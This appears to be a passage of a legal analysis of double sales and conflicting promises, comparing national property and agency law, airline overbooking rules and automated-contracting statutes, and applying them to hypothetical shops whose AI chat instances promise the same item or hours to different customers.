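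German law separates the contract of sale from the transfer of ownership. The contract obliges the shop to make the buyer the owner, but ownership of movable things normally passes only when the shop hands them over and both sides agree that it should pass. Alice and Bilal therefore have equally valid contracts, and neither owns the violin while it is on the shelf. If the shop hands it to Bilal, he becomes the owner, and Alice can claim damages. He usually keeps it even if he knew about her contract, unless he deliberately harmed her in a way that offends good morals, for instance by pressing the shop to break her contract and promising to cover the cost.

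English law can reach the same result in a different way. Under the Sale of Goods Act 1979, ownership of a specific item can pass when the contract is made, if the parties intend it to. Alice might therefore own the violin at 10:00, before paying for it or collecting it, although courts readily infer that people buying from a shop intend ownership to pass later. If she does own it, this resembles Hobbes's argument that nobody can give away a right twice. But the Act makes an exception when the seller still has the goods. If the shop delivers the violin to Bilal, and he takes it in good faith without notice of the earlier sale, he becomes the owner in place of Alice.

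So neither system treats Alice's earlier contract as voiding Bilal's. This also avoids the odd result of Hobbes's view when Alice released the shop at 10:10. Bilal's contract was valid all along, so the shop has to perform it.

The customer who loses out can claim damages, but they may be small. English courts usually start from the difference between the market price and the contract price. If Bilal agreed to pay £900 and a similar violin costs £1,100 elsewhere, he can claim £200. If he can buy one for £900, he gets back anything he has paid and little else. He might recover more for a missed audition if he had told the instance about it, because damages can cover losses that the shop should have foreseen when it made the contract. A court can also order a seller to hand over a specific item, but would be more likely to do so for a rare antique than for a factory-made violin.

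### Possession, notice and registration

Several civil codes have an article on double sales. Under Article 1198 of the French Civil Code, the buyer who first takes possession of a movable thing in good faith has priority, even if that buyer's contract is later. This is an exception to the French rule that ownership normally passes when the parties make the contract, which would favour Alice. For land, the good-faith buyer who first publishes a formal title in the land register has priority. French and German law start from opposite rules about when ownership passes, but both let Bilal keep a violin he has already collected if he didn't know about Alice. They differ mainly in cases where he did know.

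Article 1473 of the Spanish Civil Code also gives a movable thing to the first buyer to take possession in good faith. Land goes to the first buyer to register it. If nobody has registered it, it goes to the first to take possession in good faith. If nobody has done that either, it goes to the buyer with the older title, so the date of the sale, which was Hobbes's only criterion, is considered last.

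Possession cannot rank rival claims to a debt or a right to income. In the English case *Dearle v Hall* (1828), Brown was entitled to about £93 a year from his father's estate. He assigned this income first to Dearle and then to another lender, as security for money they had advanced. Neither lender notified the trustees who paid out the income. Brown later sold the same income to Hall, whose solicitor asked the trustees about earlier claims and heard of none. Hall then notified the trustees of his purchase, and the court ranked his claim ahead of the lenders' claims.

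The rule that grew out of the case ranks people who have acquired the same debt by when the debtor, or the trustee, received notice of each claim. A later buyer who already knew of an earlier claim when he paid can't gain priority by giving notice first. Anyone thinking of buying the debt can ask the debtor whether somebody else has already claimed it, so the debtor serves as a small private register. But the answer depends on the debtor's memory. In *Low v Bouverie* (1891), a trustee forgot to mention some earlier charges to a lender who asked about them, and the Court of Appeal did not make the trustee pay for the lender's loss.

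American states have public registers of land deeds, and they disagree about how much a buyer's knowledge should matter. Under a *race* statute, such as North Carolina's, the first buyer to record a deed wins. Under a *notice* statute, such as the one in Massachusetts, a later buyer wins if he had no notice of the earlier sale when he bought. Under a *race-notice* statute, such as California's, a later buyer must both lack notice and record first. Suppose that Alice buys a plot of land on Monday, and Bilal buys the same plot from the same seller on Tuesday:

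| What happens | Race | Notice | Race-notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Bilal knows nothing of Alice's purchase and records first | Bilal | Bilal | Bilal |
| (b) Bilal knows of Alice's purchase and records first | Bilal | Alice | Alice |
| (c) Bilal knows nothing of Alice's purchase, but she records on Wednesday and he records on Thursday | Alice | Bilal | Alice |

The result in case (c) depends on Alice having recorded her deed after Bilal bought. If she had recorded it on Monday, the law would treat Bilal as having notice whether or not he looked at the register, and he would lose under all three statutes. So Alice can protect herself under any of them by recording at once.

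A race statute is the easiest to apply, because a court needs only the register, not evidence of what anyone knew. But in case (b) it lets Bilal take land that he knows somebody else has bought. A notice statute prevents this, but it can lead to long arguments about what he knew. Those arguments might be shorter if he bought through an AI model, since the deployer can keep a log of everything the instance sent him, though the log won't show what he heard from a neighbour. Bilal's own knowledge is what counts under these statutes, so his instance's lack of information about Alice makes no difference to his claim.

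### Is it fair to put the earlier claim first?

Certainty is a good reason to rank claims by time. A date is usually easy to check, and nobody has to decide whether Alice's plans matter more than Bilal's. Buyers can also work out how their claims rank before they spend any money. Under a rule based on need, Alice would have to wonder whether someone needier might appear before Saturday.

A time rule also makes favouritism harder. Without one, the shop could sell to a friend of the owner, or to whichever customer would pay more, and invent a reason afterwards. But the rule doesn't prevent this if the shop keeps the only record of when it made each promise, because the shop can alter that record. Even with an honest record, it can let favoured customers in early.

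The argument from reliance seems stronger morally. By the time Bilal arrives, Alice may have turned down another violin or booked a lesson. The longer she has had the promise, the more likely she is to have made plans around it, which is a good reason to prefer her if she has had it for a month. In VIOLIN she has had it for five minutes, and Bilal could easily be the one who relied more by the end of the day. The date of a promise is a rough guide to reliance, so if reliance is what matters, it is often better to look at what each person did.

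Timing also depends a lot on luck. Alice may have opened the chat at 10:00 because her bus was early. When many people want the same thing, the order can depend on who has the faster connection or the better software. Trading firms have paid for microwave links between Chicago and New Jersey that carry their orders a few milliseconds faster, and people who resell concert tickets use bots to beat ordinary fans. If Alice and Bilal each had an AI agent shopping for them, a rule of "first come, first served" would reward whoever had the quicker agent. (What "first" even means between separate computers is a further problem.)

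Time order also ignores need. Hospital emergency departments treat a heart attack before a sprained wrist, even if the person with the wrist has waited for an hour. Most sales are less serious, and a shop isn't especially skilled at judging need. I think time order is a sensible default when the stakes look similar, the gap between commitments is long enough for someone to have relied on the first, and the record is trustworthy. The first two conditions are doubtful in VIOLIN, and there is no gap in NO ORDER.

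### Need, shares, lots and volunteers

One alternative is to give the violin to whoever has more at stake. If Bilal has an audition on Monday and Alice wants a decoration, this seems better than comparing timestamps. But customers who know the rule have a reason to exaggerate, and an instance usually has no evidence beyond what they say. Selling to the higher bidder tests their claims to some extent, but a rich person with a mild preference can outbid a poor person with an urgent need. Ranking claims by need works best when the need is easy to verify and hard to fake.

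The law sometimes divides a shortage among claimants instead of ranking them by time. When a company goes bankrupt, its ordinary unsecured creditors generally receive the same fraction of what it owes them, regardless of when it borrowed from them. The Sale of Goods Act has a similar rule for buyers who have paid for part of an identified bulk, such as grain in a ship's hold. If there isn't enough for everyone, each buyer's share is reduced in proportion. The American Uniform Commercial Code lets a seller divide limited supplies among customers in a "fair and reasonable" way after certain unforeseen events, but a seller who simply promised too much can't count on that excuse.

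In FRIDAY HOURS, equal shares and proportional shares are the same, because each customer was promised 4 hours. They differ if the promises are for 6, 4 and 2 hours, which also add up to 12. Proportional sharing gives each customer 10/12 of the promised time, or 5 hours, 3 hours 20 minutes and 1 hour 40 minutes. Equal sharing, with nobody getting more than the promised amount, gives 4, 4 and 2 hours, so the whole shortage falls on the customer who was promised 6. Either method can waste time. If each repair takes a full 4 hours, giving three customers 3 hours 20 minutes each means that no repair is finished.

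A lottery suits things that can't be shared. It gives Alice and Bilal an equal chance even if one has a faster connection, and it works in NO ORDER. But the customers need some way to check the draw, or the shop could redraw until it liked the result. A lottery also ignores reliance and need, so it is most attractive when the claims are otherwise about equal.

The shop could also pay one of them to step aside. If Alice accepts £60 to wait a week for the next violin, she releases the shop from its promise, so no promise is broken. None of the other methods can do this for a violin. The offer also helps show who needs the violin more, since a customer with an audition on Monday will probably refuse an amount that a casual buyer would take. It is an imperfect test, because someone short of money may accept £60 for a sacrifice that a richer person wouldn't make for £600. Airlines have used this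 method on a large scale.

### Airline overbooking

Airlines often sell more seats than a plane has because they expect some passengers not to turn up. If too many turn up, the airline cannot seat everyone it promised to carry. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Airline Passenger Denied Boarding*, American regulators first issued a rule in 1967 that required airlines to set priority rules for deciding whom to leave behind and, with some exceptions, to pay those passengers between $25 and $200.

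The current version, in the eCFR's *Part 250—Oversales*, requires the airline to ask for volunteers before it uses any other priority. The airline may offer them any amount, but it must tell the passengers it approaches whether they could lose their seats anyway and what it would then owe them. Without that information, a passenger might accept a $100 voucher when the airline would otherwise owe $1,000.

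If too few people volunteer, the airline applies its own priority rules, which must not be unreasonable or unfairly prejudicial. The rules may be based on factors such as check-in time, fare, frequent-flyer status, disability and whether the passenger is an unaccompanied minor. This list is open-ended but doesn't mention booking time, so someone who booked in January can lose a seat to someone who booked in June and checked in earlier. Once a passenger has checked in on time and a gate agent has accepted the boarding pass, the airline can't remove that passenger to make room for another, so having the pass accepted has a similar effect to taking possession of the violin. The airline can still remove the passenger for other reasons, such as safety or disruptive behaviour.

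For a domestic flight, the airline owes a bumped passenger nothing if the replacement is due to arrive within an hour of the original time. If it is due between one and two hours late, the airline must pay at least 200% of the one-way fare or $1,075, whichever is lower. For longer delays, the figures are 400% and $2,150. This formula is easy to apply, but it bases compensation on the fare rather than the passenger's loss. For a three-hour delay, a passenger with a $300 ticket should get $1,200 and one with a $60 ticket should get $240, even if the second missed a funeral and the first missed nothing.

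Airlines in the European Union must already seek volunteers first and pay passengers whom they refuse to carry €250, €400 or €600, depending on distance. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) revises these rules. It keeps the amounts but requires payment within seven days. It also forbids airlines to bump certain passengers with specific needs against their will, which is a narrow version of the greater-stake rule. Volunteers keep their right to the standard compensation unless they explicitly agree to take something else, such as a voucher. SkyRefund's *What the EU's 2026 Passenger Rights Reform Means for You* (2026), a guide from a company that handles passengers' claims, gives 22 October 2026 as the date the reform entered into force. Most of the new rules apply only from 23 October 2027.

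Volunteers resolve most cases in the United States. In 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Air Travel Consumer Report* (2026), 290,413 passengers gave up their seats voluntarily and airlines bumped 24,596 against their will, so about 92% were volunteers. The U.S. Department of Transportation's figures for January to June 2026 show large differences between airlines that operate under the same rule:

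| Airline network | Volunteers | Bumped against their will | Volunteers and bumped passengers per 10,000 carried | Bumped against their will per 10,000 carried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | 57,077 | 0 | 6.2 | 0.00 |
| American | 42,921 | 5,247 | 4.8 | 0.52 |
| Frontier | 1,331 | 2,475 | 2.2 | 1.42 |
| All reporting airlines | 146,736 | 8,975 | 3.6 | 0.21 |

Relative to its size, Delta left passengers behind almost three times as often as Frontier, but all of them had agreed. So an organisation can make many conflicting promises without imposing the loss on anyone, if it is willing to pay enough. The figures don't show what each airline offered. Frontier's low fares may partly explain the difference, because they reduce what it owes to passengers it bumps and so give it less reason to offer volunteers more.

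Over the long term, though, involuntary bumping fell mainly because fewer passengers were left behind in total. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Passengers Boarded and Denied Boarding by the Largest U.S. Air Carriers* (2012) lists 67,000 people bumped against their will in 1990, or about 1.6 per 10,000 passengers. The rate in 2025 was 0.28. Volunteers already made up 89% of those left behind in 1990, but the total left behind, including volunteers, fell from about 15 per 10,000 passengers to 3.5. The two sets of figures may not cover exactly the same airlines, but they suggest that passengers gained more from having fewer conflicts than from better ways of settling them.

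### Applying the rules to the violin and the technician

The airline method works well in VIOLIN. Before either customer collects the violin, the shop can tell both of them what happened and offer something to whoever is willing to wait. It should make the offer to Bilal as well as Alice, since either might accept less than the other. If both refuse, the shop still needs a fallback, as airlines do.

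Rules about ownership are much less useful in FRIDAY HOURS, because nobody can take possession of a technician's Friday in advance. All three customers have personal claims, and contract law doesn't rank them by date. The firm will have to pay damages to any customer whose contract it breaks. But it is only 2 hours short, so it could pay one customer to move the last 2 hours of an appointment to Monday, or two customers to move an hour each.

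| Rule | VIOLIN | FRIDAY HOURS | What the rule needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest promise | Alice | The first two customers get 4 hours each and the third gets 2 | A reliable record of when each promise was made |
| First to take possession | Whoever collects it first, if in good faith where the law requires that | Doesn't apply | No register |
| First to register | Whoever registers first | The first two to register get 4 hours each and the third gets 2 | A register open to all the customers |
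| Greater stake | Bilal, if he has the audition | The customers with the most urgent repairs | Evidence of need |
| Equal shares | Doesn't work, unless they agree to share the violin | 3 hours 20 minutes each | A complete list of promises |
| Lot | Either, with equal chances | Two drawn customers get 4 hours each and the third gets 2 | A complete list and a draw that customers can check |
| Paid volunteers | Whoever doesn't accept the offer | Everyone, with 2 hours moved to another day | A way to reach the customers in time |

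Only the "first to register" rule strictly needs a public register, since without one nobody can register a claim. A notice rule can work without one, but then a later buyer will seldom have notice of the earlier sale, and the earlier buyer will often lose. The other rules can work with the shop's private records, as long as customers have some reason to trust those records.

Governments keep land registers because land is valuable and lasts a long time, and buyers can afford to search before they pay. A state register of promises about ordinary violins would cost more than it was worth. The shop could get much of the benefit by marking the violin "reserved" on its website as soon as an instance promises it to someone. Bilal could then see that another customer had a claim. The instance he was talking to could see it too, if the shop had set it up to check the page first. A technician's calendar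 with the promised hours blocked out would serve the same purpose in FRIDAY HOURS, if it added up all the bookings instead of comparing them two at a time.

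## Court cases on one principal whose agents made inconsistent contracts

If the shop's sales staff were human, Bilal's claim to the violin would depend on whether the assistant who dealt with him had the power to commit the shop. This is a question of agency law, under which an agent can make contracts that bind the principal they act for. A few courts have dealt with owners whose agents promised the same property to two buyers. In the case most like VIOLIN, a Minnesota court decided in 1885 that the second buyer had no claim against the owner. Most later rules would protect a buyer who had no way of knowing about the first sale.

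The cases apply to AI instances only by analogy, because a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense (Kleinberger 2011).

### How an agent gains and loses the power to bind

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of American case law called Restatements. Courts often follow them, but Rasmusen (2001), in *Agency Law and Contract Formation*, notes that they don't bind judges. Under the Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has *actual authority* to do something when the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants the agent to do it. For example, an owner who tells an agent "sell my piano for £500 or more" gives the agent actual authority to do that.

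An agent has *apparent authority* when the buyer reasonably believes that the agent can act for the principal, and that belief can be traced to something the principal said or did. In one of Rasmusen's examples, a company's head office tells a customer that its sales manager can sell flour without confirmation. The head office later withdraws that permission but doesn't tell the customer. The manager has lost actual authority, but a sale to that customer would still bind the company.

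A principal who never vouched for an agent can also be liable through *estoppel*, which stops someone from relying on a fact after misleading another person about it. The principal must have carelessly caused the buyer's mistaken belief, or known about it and not taken reasonable steps to correct it. The buyer must also have acted on the belief and suffered a loss as a result.

Actual authority ends when the principal revokes it and the agent has notice of this, or when circumstances change so much that the agent should realise the principal would no longer agree to the act. Apparent authority lasts until the buyer can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has actual authority. An agent can therefore still have apparent authority after losing actual authority.

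### *Ahern v. Baker*

The facts of *Ahern v. Baker*, a Supreme Court of Minnesota case, are close to those of VIOLIN. On 9 September 1884, a landowner separately authorised two agents, Wheeler and Fairchild, to sell the same piece of land. Wheeler sold it that day, and the owner's title passed to the buyer by deed. On 10 September, Fairchild, who had no notice of the sale, contracted to sell the land to someone else. The owner refused to go through with the second contract, and the second buyer sued for damages.

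The court ruled for the owner, reasoning that an agent's authority can end without notice if the principal dies, the property is destroyed, or the principal sells the property. An owner may employ several agents, and a sale by one ends the others' authority to sell unless the owner's contract with them requires notice. By dealing with an agent, the second buyer took the risk that the agent's authority had already ended.

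Hobbes would also have denied the second buyer a claim, because the owner had nothing left to give. But the court's argument was about Fairchild's power to make the contract, and it wouldn't have helped an owner who signed the second contract in person. People can bind themselves to sell things they don't own, and they owe damages if they can't deliver. So the buyer lost because the owner had used an agent, which seems a poor reason to deny his claim.

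The decision is also narrow. Both men were special agents. A Virginia court explained in *Davis v. Gordon* that a special agent has authority to do a single act, while a general agent can do everything connected with a particular trade or business. Wheeler's sale was complete, so the owner no longer had the land. And nothing in the case suggested an estoppel, which might have arisen if the owner had led the second buyer to think that Fairchild could still sell.

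### Two changes to the facts

If Wheeler had only signed a contract on 9 September, with the deed to follow a month later, the comparison with death or destruction would be much weaker, because on 10 September the owner would still have had the land and could have given it to either buyer. It is hard to see why Fairchild's authority should end when nobody had told him anything and the owner could still do what he promised. The owner might reply that signing a contract is already a sale, and the wording of *Ahern* leaves some room for that. American courts also often treat someone with an enforceable contract to buy land as its owner for some purposes, even before there is a deed. If Fairchild still had authority, the owner had two binding contracts. Which buyer got the land might then depend on the local recording statute, and the owner would owe damages to the other.

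Now suppose the land had already been sold, as it really had, but the owner had told the second buyer that Fairchild was handling the sale. The buyer could then rely on apparent authority, as the buyer did in the Arkansas case *Moore v. Marks* (1955). The Moores employed a dealer called Barry to sell their property, and Marks offered $13,500. On Friday evening the Moores signed a contract at that price, and Barry left it with Marks, who had until noon on Tuesday to pay a deposit. On Saturday the Moores received a better offer. By his own account, Mr Moore telephoned Barry, said the deal was off and told him to collect the contract before Marks signed it. On Monday Marks, unaware of this, signed the contract and gave Barry the deposit.

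The court held that the Moores had to sell to Marks, even if Mr Moore's account of the telephone call was true. The Moores knew that Barry was negotiating with Marks, and they had given Barry a signed document to show Marks. After that, only notice to Marks could end Barry's apparent authority. The court added that a buyer isn't bound by an agent's private instructions if he doesn't know about them, even if the agent is only a special agent.

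The Moores still owned the property, so the court could order them to convey it to Marks. If they had conveyed it to the better bidder on Saturday, Marks might have received only damages, but the reasons for protecting him would have been just as strong. *Moore v. Marks* doesn't contradict *Ahern*, where the court left open what would happen if the owner had misled the buyer. But it makes relying on *Ahern* risky for owners who have given a buyer any reason to trust the agent.

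### Later cases and rules

Several later courts cited *Ahern* in deciding a different question, whether an owner owed a commission to an agent who had lost the sale. In *White & Hoskins v. Benton* (1903), an Iowa court applied *Ahern*'s rule against brokers seeking a commission and wrongly described *Ahern* as a commission case. The Supreme Court of Vermont's *Dindo v. Cappelletti* (1951) and the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Ulysses F. Des Rivieres vs. Marie M. Sullivan* (1924) were also commission disputes.

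A broker knows that an owner may hire other brokers, and can ask to be told about a sale or refuse to work without an exclusive right. A buyer may not know that other agents exist, so even if the rule is fair to brokers, that only weakly supports using it against buyers.

The Iowa court also quoted an argument that an agent's authority derives from the principal's own right and generally cannot "exist longer than the original authority". This explains why an agent can't transfer land the principal no longer owns. The argument is less convincing when the agent only promises to sell the land, because the owner could still have made that promise in person and been liable for breaking it.

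The comparison with a principal's death is also weaker than it once was. In *Termination Of Agent's Authority*, part of a treatise on contracts, Samuel Williston wrote that death seemed to end an agent's power even if nobody involved knew, but that several courts had found this too harsh and had required notice for many acts. The American Law Institute now treats an individual principal's death as ending actual authority only when the agent has notice of it. If an agent without notice of the principal's death can still bind the estate, it would be odd if an agent without notice of a sale couldn't bind a living owner.

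Under the Restatement, the second buyer in *Ahern* would probably have won. Fairchild had received his instructions only the day before, had heard nothing since, and reasonably believed that the owner wanted him to sell. He still had actual authority, so the buyer wouldn't need to prove that the owner had presented him as authorized. The owner could best reply that Fairchild should have guessed he was no longer wanted to sell, for instance because he knew that Wheeler was showing the land to keen buyers that afternoon.

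Other rules depend on what the buyer knew. UNIDROIT is an intergovernmental organisation that drafts model rules for international contracts. Under its *Authority of Agents*, the end of an agent's authority doesn't affect a buyer who neither knew nor ought to have known of it, whatever the reason it ended. In one illustration, a retailer has often ordered goods through a sales representative, who keeps taking orders after the principal goes bankrupt. Official publicity about the bankruptcy isn't enough to count as notice to the retailer.

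Under a similar rule in *Section 208 of The Indian Contract Act, 1872*, the end of an agent's authority takes effect for the agent when the agent learns of it, and for other people when they learn of it. If a principal posts a letter revoking an agent's authority and the agent sells the principal's goods before the letter arrives, the sale binds the principal, who also owes the agent the agreed commission.

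| Change to the facts of *Ahern* | Reasoning in *Ahern* | Restatement | UNIDROIT's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The owner owes the second buyer nothing | The owner owes damages, unless Fairchild should have realised that the land was gone | The owner owes damages, unless the buyer ought to have known that Fairchild's authority had ended |
| Wheeler has signed a contract but there is no deed yet | Unclear | The same, if the owner chooses the first buyer | The same, if the owner chooses the first buyer |
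| The owner has told the second buyer that Fairchild can sell | The owner probably owes damages | The owner owes damages, even if Fairchild knew about Wheeler's sale | The same as with no change |

None of these rules gives the second buyer the land if the first buyer already has good title. Under Philippine law, when one buyer contracts with the agent and another with the principal, the earlier contract generally prevails, subject to the rules on double sales. The principal pays damages to the other buyer if the agent acted in good faith.

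Rasmusen argues that much of agency law can be explained as placing a loss on whoever could have avoided it most easily. In *Ahern* that was probably the owner, who knew there were two agents and could have told each to check before signing. The buyer could have searched the land register, but a deed from the day before might not have been in it.

In *Wilde v Watson* (1878), an owner had already contracted to sell a house when his estate agent, who did not know this, signed a contract with other buyers. The owner's lawyers argued that the first sale had revoked the agent's authority. The Irish Chancery Division held that the agent had never had authority to conclude a sale, because an estate agent's job is to find a buyer and pass on the offer. The second contract would therefore have failed even without the first, although lawyers sometimes cite the case in disputes about double sales.

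Estate agents are still in much the same position in some places. NC Realtors' *Authority of Agent to Bind Client to Sales Contract*, a guide from a North Carolina trade association, discusses a seller whose agent accepted an offer by email. The association thinks the email didn't bind the seller, because its standard agreement doesn't give agents the power to accept offers. Anyone comparing an instance to an agent should therefore first check whether the deployer allowed the instance to make sales.

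### Does one agent's knowledge count as the principal's?

The second buyer in *Ahern* might have argued that the owner knew about Wheeler's sale on 9 September, because Wheeler did. The Court of Civil Appeals of Texas (1927) stated the usual doctrine, called *imputed knowledge*, that whatever an agent learns in the course of the agency counts as known to the principal. The doctrine stops principals from avoiding responsibility by arranging not to learn what their agents know.

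The doctrine treats a principal as knowing what an agent knows, but it doesn't follow that a second agent or a buyer is treated as knowing it too. Fairchild didn't know about the first contract, and under the Restatement his ignorance preserved his authority. If the law treated him as knowing whatever Wheeler knew, the buyer would be worse off because of a fact that neither the buyer nor Fairchild could have discovered from the other. Imputed knowledge therefore works mainly against the owner, who can't excuse the second contract by saying that Wheeler hadn't reported the first.

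Whether the owner has deceived anyone is less clear. Fairchild said the land was for sale and believed it, while the owner is treated as knowing it had already been sold. In the English case *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), the Court of Appeal refused to combine an agent's innocent statement with his principal's knowledge to establish fraud. American courts have sometimes been more willing to combine what different employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a court allowed a jury to treat a bank as knowing everything its employees collectively knew about a customer's cash withdrawals. But that case concerned a duty to report transactions, which a bank could otherwise escape by dividing the work among employees. Whether there was deception may not matter much to a disappointed buyer, because a claim for breach of contract doesn't require proof that anyone lied.

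Imputed knowledge played a part in *Manila Remnant Co. v. CA* (1990), a Philippine case in which a single agent sold the same land twice. Manila Remnant owned a housing development and left its sales to a firm run by Artemio Valencia, who was also Manila Remnant's president. On 3 March 1970 the firm contracted to sell two lots to Oscar and Carmen Ventanilla for 66,571 pesos, payable over ten years. Ten days later Valencia sold the lots again, on paper, to one of his sales agents, who paid nothing. He then recorded the Ventanillas' instalments under the sales agent's name. The Ventanillas discovered this in 1978, by which time they believed they had paid about 73,000 pesos including interest.

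The lower courts upheld the Ventanillas' contracts and cancelled the later ones. The only question left for the Supreme Court was whether Manila Remnant had to share liability for damages with Valencia's firm. The company said it had not known about the fraud, but the court held it liable, partly because Valencia ran both companies and partly because Manila Remnant had let the firm operate freely and supervised it badly. The court said Manila Remnant "could and should have devised a system" for monitoring its agent's sales.

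This case differs considerably from VIOLIN, because Valencia was dishonest and the second buyer was a sham. The point about supervision applies more readily. A company that lets others make contracts in its name, and has no way of noticing when they sell the same thing twice, can't expect much sympathy for saying it didn't know.

### What the agent owes the disappointed buyer

If the owner isn't liable, the buyer may seek compensation from the agent. Fairchild had in effect told the buyer that he had authority to sell the land, which was false by the Minnesota court's reasoning. Many courts hold that people who claim to act for someone else implicitly promise that they have authority to do so. This promise is called a *warranty of authority*. In *Hedgecock v. Tate* (1915), a North Carolina court explained that an agent without authority can be personally liable to someone who relied on this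 promise in good faith, but not to someone who knew the agent lacked it.

The agent's honesty is usually no defence. In the English case *Yonge v Toynbee* (1910), solicitors kept defending a lawsuit without knowing that their client had become legally incapable, which had ended their authority. They had to pay the other side's costs. Under UNIDROIT's rule, damages should put the buyer in the position he would have been in if the agent had had authority. If a similar violin would cost Bilal £200 more elsewhere, he could claim the £200 from the agent instead of the shop.

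The Michigan Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *King v. Russell* (1936). Rose Ball had asked Russell, an estate agent, to find a buyer for a farm. In March 1935 he took $50 from two buyers as a first payment towards the $1,000 price, and signed the receipt as agent. But Samuel Blair, Mrs Ball's former husband, had held the deed since 1929. She hadn't told Russell because she supposed he knew. Blair sold the farm to someone else, and the buyers sued Russell for their lost profit. The trial judge awarded them $1,500.

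The Supreme Court reversed this without ordering a new trial. Russell had acted honestly and had good reason to think he represented the owner. He had signed only as an agent, so he wasn't a party to the contract, and the court refused to bind him to it.

That answers only part of the buyers' case. Williston agreed, in a section of his treatise titled *Agent's Liability When The Principal Though Disclosed Is Not Bound*, that an agent who clearly signs for someone else isn't liable on the contract itself. But he thought the better view was that the agent is liable on the implied warranty. The Michigan court didn't discuss that possibility, although the buyers wanted compensation for the kind of loss that a warranty would cover. The judges called the case "an odd one" and could find none like it, so it is a weak basis for a general rule that honest agents owe nothing.

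Combining *Ahern* with a strict warranty would be unfair. The owner, who created the risk by hiring two agents, would owe the buyer nothing, while Fairchild, who did as he was asked, would owe the buyer damages. Fairchild might be able to recover the damages from the owner, but only after a second dispute. Keeping the owner bound until Fairchild or the buyer hears of the first sale avoids this, because the buyer then has a valid contract with the owner and loses nothing through any lack of authority.

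The warranty would be of little use to Bilal, because an instance has no money. Rasmusen sets aside cases where the agent can pay, because agents often can't, and asks how to divide the loss between the principal and the third party. When the agent is an instance, only those two can bear the loss.

### Applying the cases to the shop and the technician

In VIOLIN, much depends on how the shop presents its assistant. If the shop invites customers to buy through the chat on its website, the instance is more like a general agent than like Fairchild, who had authority for one sale. Customers can reasonably believe that it speaks for the shop. A private instruction never to promise the last item in stock wouldn't help the shop against Bilal, who can't see it, just as Marks couldn't hear Mr Moore's telephone call. But if the shop states clearly on its website that the assistant only answers questions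 and that sales happen at the checkout, the shop is closer to the owner in *Wilde v Watson*, and perhaps neither customer has a contract.

Assuming the assistant can sell, the shop should be liable to both customers. It can't easily rely on *Ahern*, because it held its assistant out to the public and the violin is still on the shelf. The shop could also have prevented the problem most easily, since Bilal could only have asked an instance that didn't know about Alice.

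A "reserved" notice on the website would also help the shop legally, because if Bilal ignored it, he could hardly claim he reasonably believed the instance could sell him the violin. The notice needs to be where he would see it, since a line in a long set of terms may not be enough.

If the shop was liable to both customers and Alice drops out at 10:10, it must sell the violin to Bilal. By the reasoning in *Ahern*, however, the second instance had no authority at 10:05, and Alice's change of mind doesn't restore it. Bilal could then get the violin only if the shop chose to *ratify* his contract, which means approving it afterwards so that it counts as authorised from the beginning. Under UNIDROIT's rules, Bilal could withdraw at any time before the shop ratified if he hadn't known that the instance lacked authority.

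NO ORDER is difficult for a court that wants to follow *Ahern*, because the rule works only if one sale came first. The shop would have to argue that Bilal's sale ended the authority of the instance Alice dealt with, or the reverse, and it can't prove either. Under rules based on notice, both contracts bind the shop whichever came first, because neither the instances nor the customers knew of the other sale.

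FRIDAY HOURS fits *Ahern* even less well. The first booking leaves 6 hours and the second leaves 2, so no single sale uses up all the firm's hours. At most, the third instance's authority has shrunk from 4 hours to 2. UNIDROIT applies its notice rule to restrictions of authority as well as to its complete loss, so the third customer, who knew of no restriction, can hold the firm to all 4 hours. The firm can sell hours it doesn't have and then hire another technician to work them, which makes this result less harsh.

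Imputed knowledge is also more useful here than in VIOLIN, because the conflict appears only when someone adds up all three bookings. If the firm is treated as knowing what each instance learned, it could not easily argue that nobody could have noticed the conflict.

### Why agency law doesn't reach OWN CONDUCT

Agency requires a principal who has agreed to have someone else act on their behalf. Nobody asked the instance to promise Chen that it would never help with a rebuttal, and the instance didn't claim to speak for anyone else. Similarly, if a human sales assistant promises never to criticise a customer's novel, the promise is personal and doesn't involve the assistant's employer.

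To establish that the deployer gave the instance apparent authority, Chen would have to show that something the deployer said or did made it reasonable to think the company was making a commitment about his essay. Offering a general assistant to the public is hardly enough. He would have a much stronger argument if the company had advertised that its assistant would keep any promise about its future behaviour, and the case would then be an ordinary one with the deployer as principal.

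The model is no easier to treat as the principal. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement, whether something other than an individual can be a principal depends on the law that governs it. A company can be a principal because the law gives it the power to make contracts, but the law doesn't generally give that power to a set of weights. The model, as something separate from its instances, also never told any of them to speak for the rest.

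If "I" was meant to cover other instances, the instance was like an employee who signs a pledge for colleagues who never agreed to it. The colleagues aren't bound, so agency law gives Dana's instance no reason to refuse her the rebuttal. The deployer probably can't fix this by ratifying the promise, because people can normally ratify only acts that someone claimed to do on their behalf. If the deployer wants Chen to be able to rely on what he was told, it will have to make him a new promise in its own name and tell Dana's instance about it.

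## How the law attributes agreements made by AI agents

Legislators have mostly treated the software as a tool and bound whoever uses it, which is simpler than adapting agency law to AI instances. Under this approach, the shop is the promisor in VIOLIN, whichever instance was talking. This doesn't settle which customer should get the violin.

### Statutes on automated contracts

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999, is law in every American state except New York, which has its own statute on electronic records. The Act calls a program that acts without human review an "electronic agent." Its official comments compare such a program to a tool, whose user is responsible for the results. Two electronic agents can make a contract with each other even if no human knew about it, and an electronic agent can also make one with a person. So the shop can't get out of either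 sale by pointing out that no employee read the conversations.

Treating the instance as a tool also removes the argument that won *Ahern v. Baker*. A tool has no authority that an earlier sale could end without notice, so the shop is like an owner who signed both contracts in person. But the Act leaves the choice between the two contracts to ordinary contract and property law.

The United Nations commission on international trade law adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 and published it with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). The Model Law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another method. The guide explains that this is the person with the strongest link to the action, judged by factors such as who deployed the system, who controls its settings and who benefits. In VIOLIN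 that is the shop, even if the model runs on the model developer's computers. The shop may have a claim against the developer, but the Model Law doesn't cover such claims.

The Model Law keeps attribution separate from liability. It also prevents a firm from excusing a broken contract merely because it used an automated system. Like the American Act, it has no rule for which contract takes priority when valid contracts conflict.

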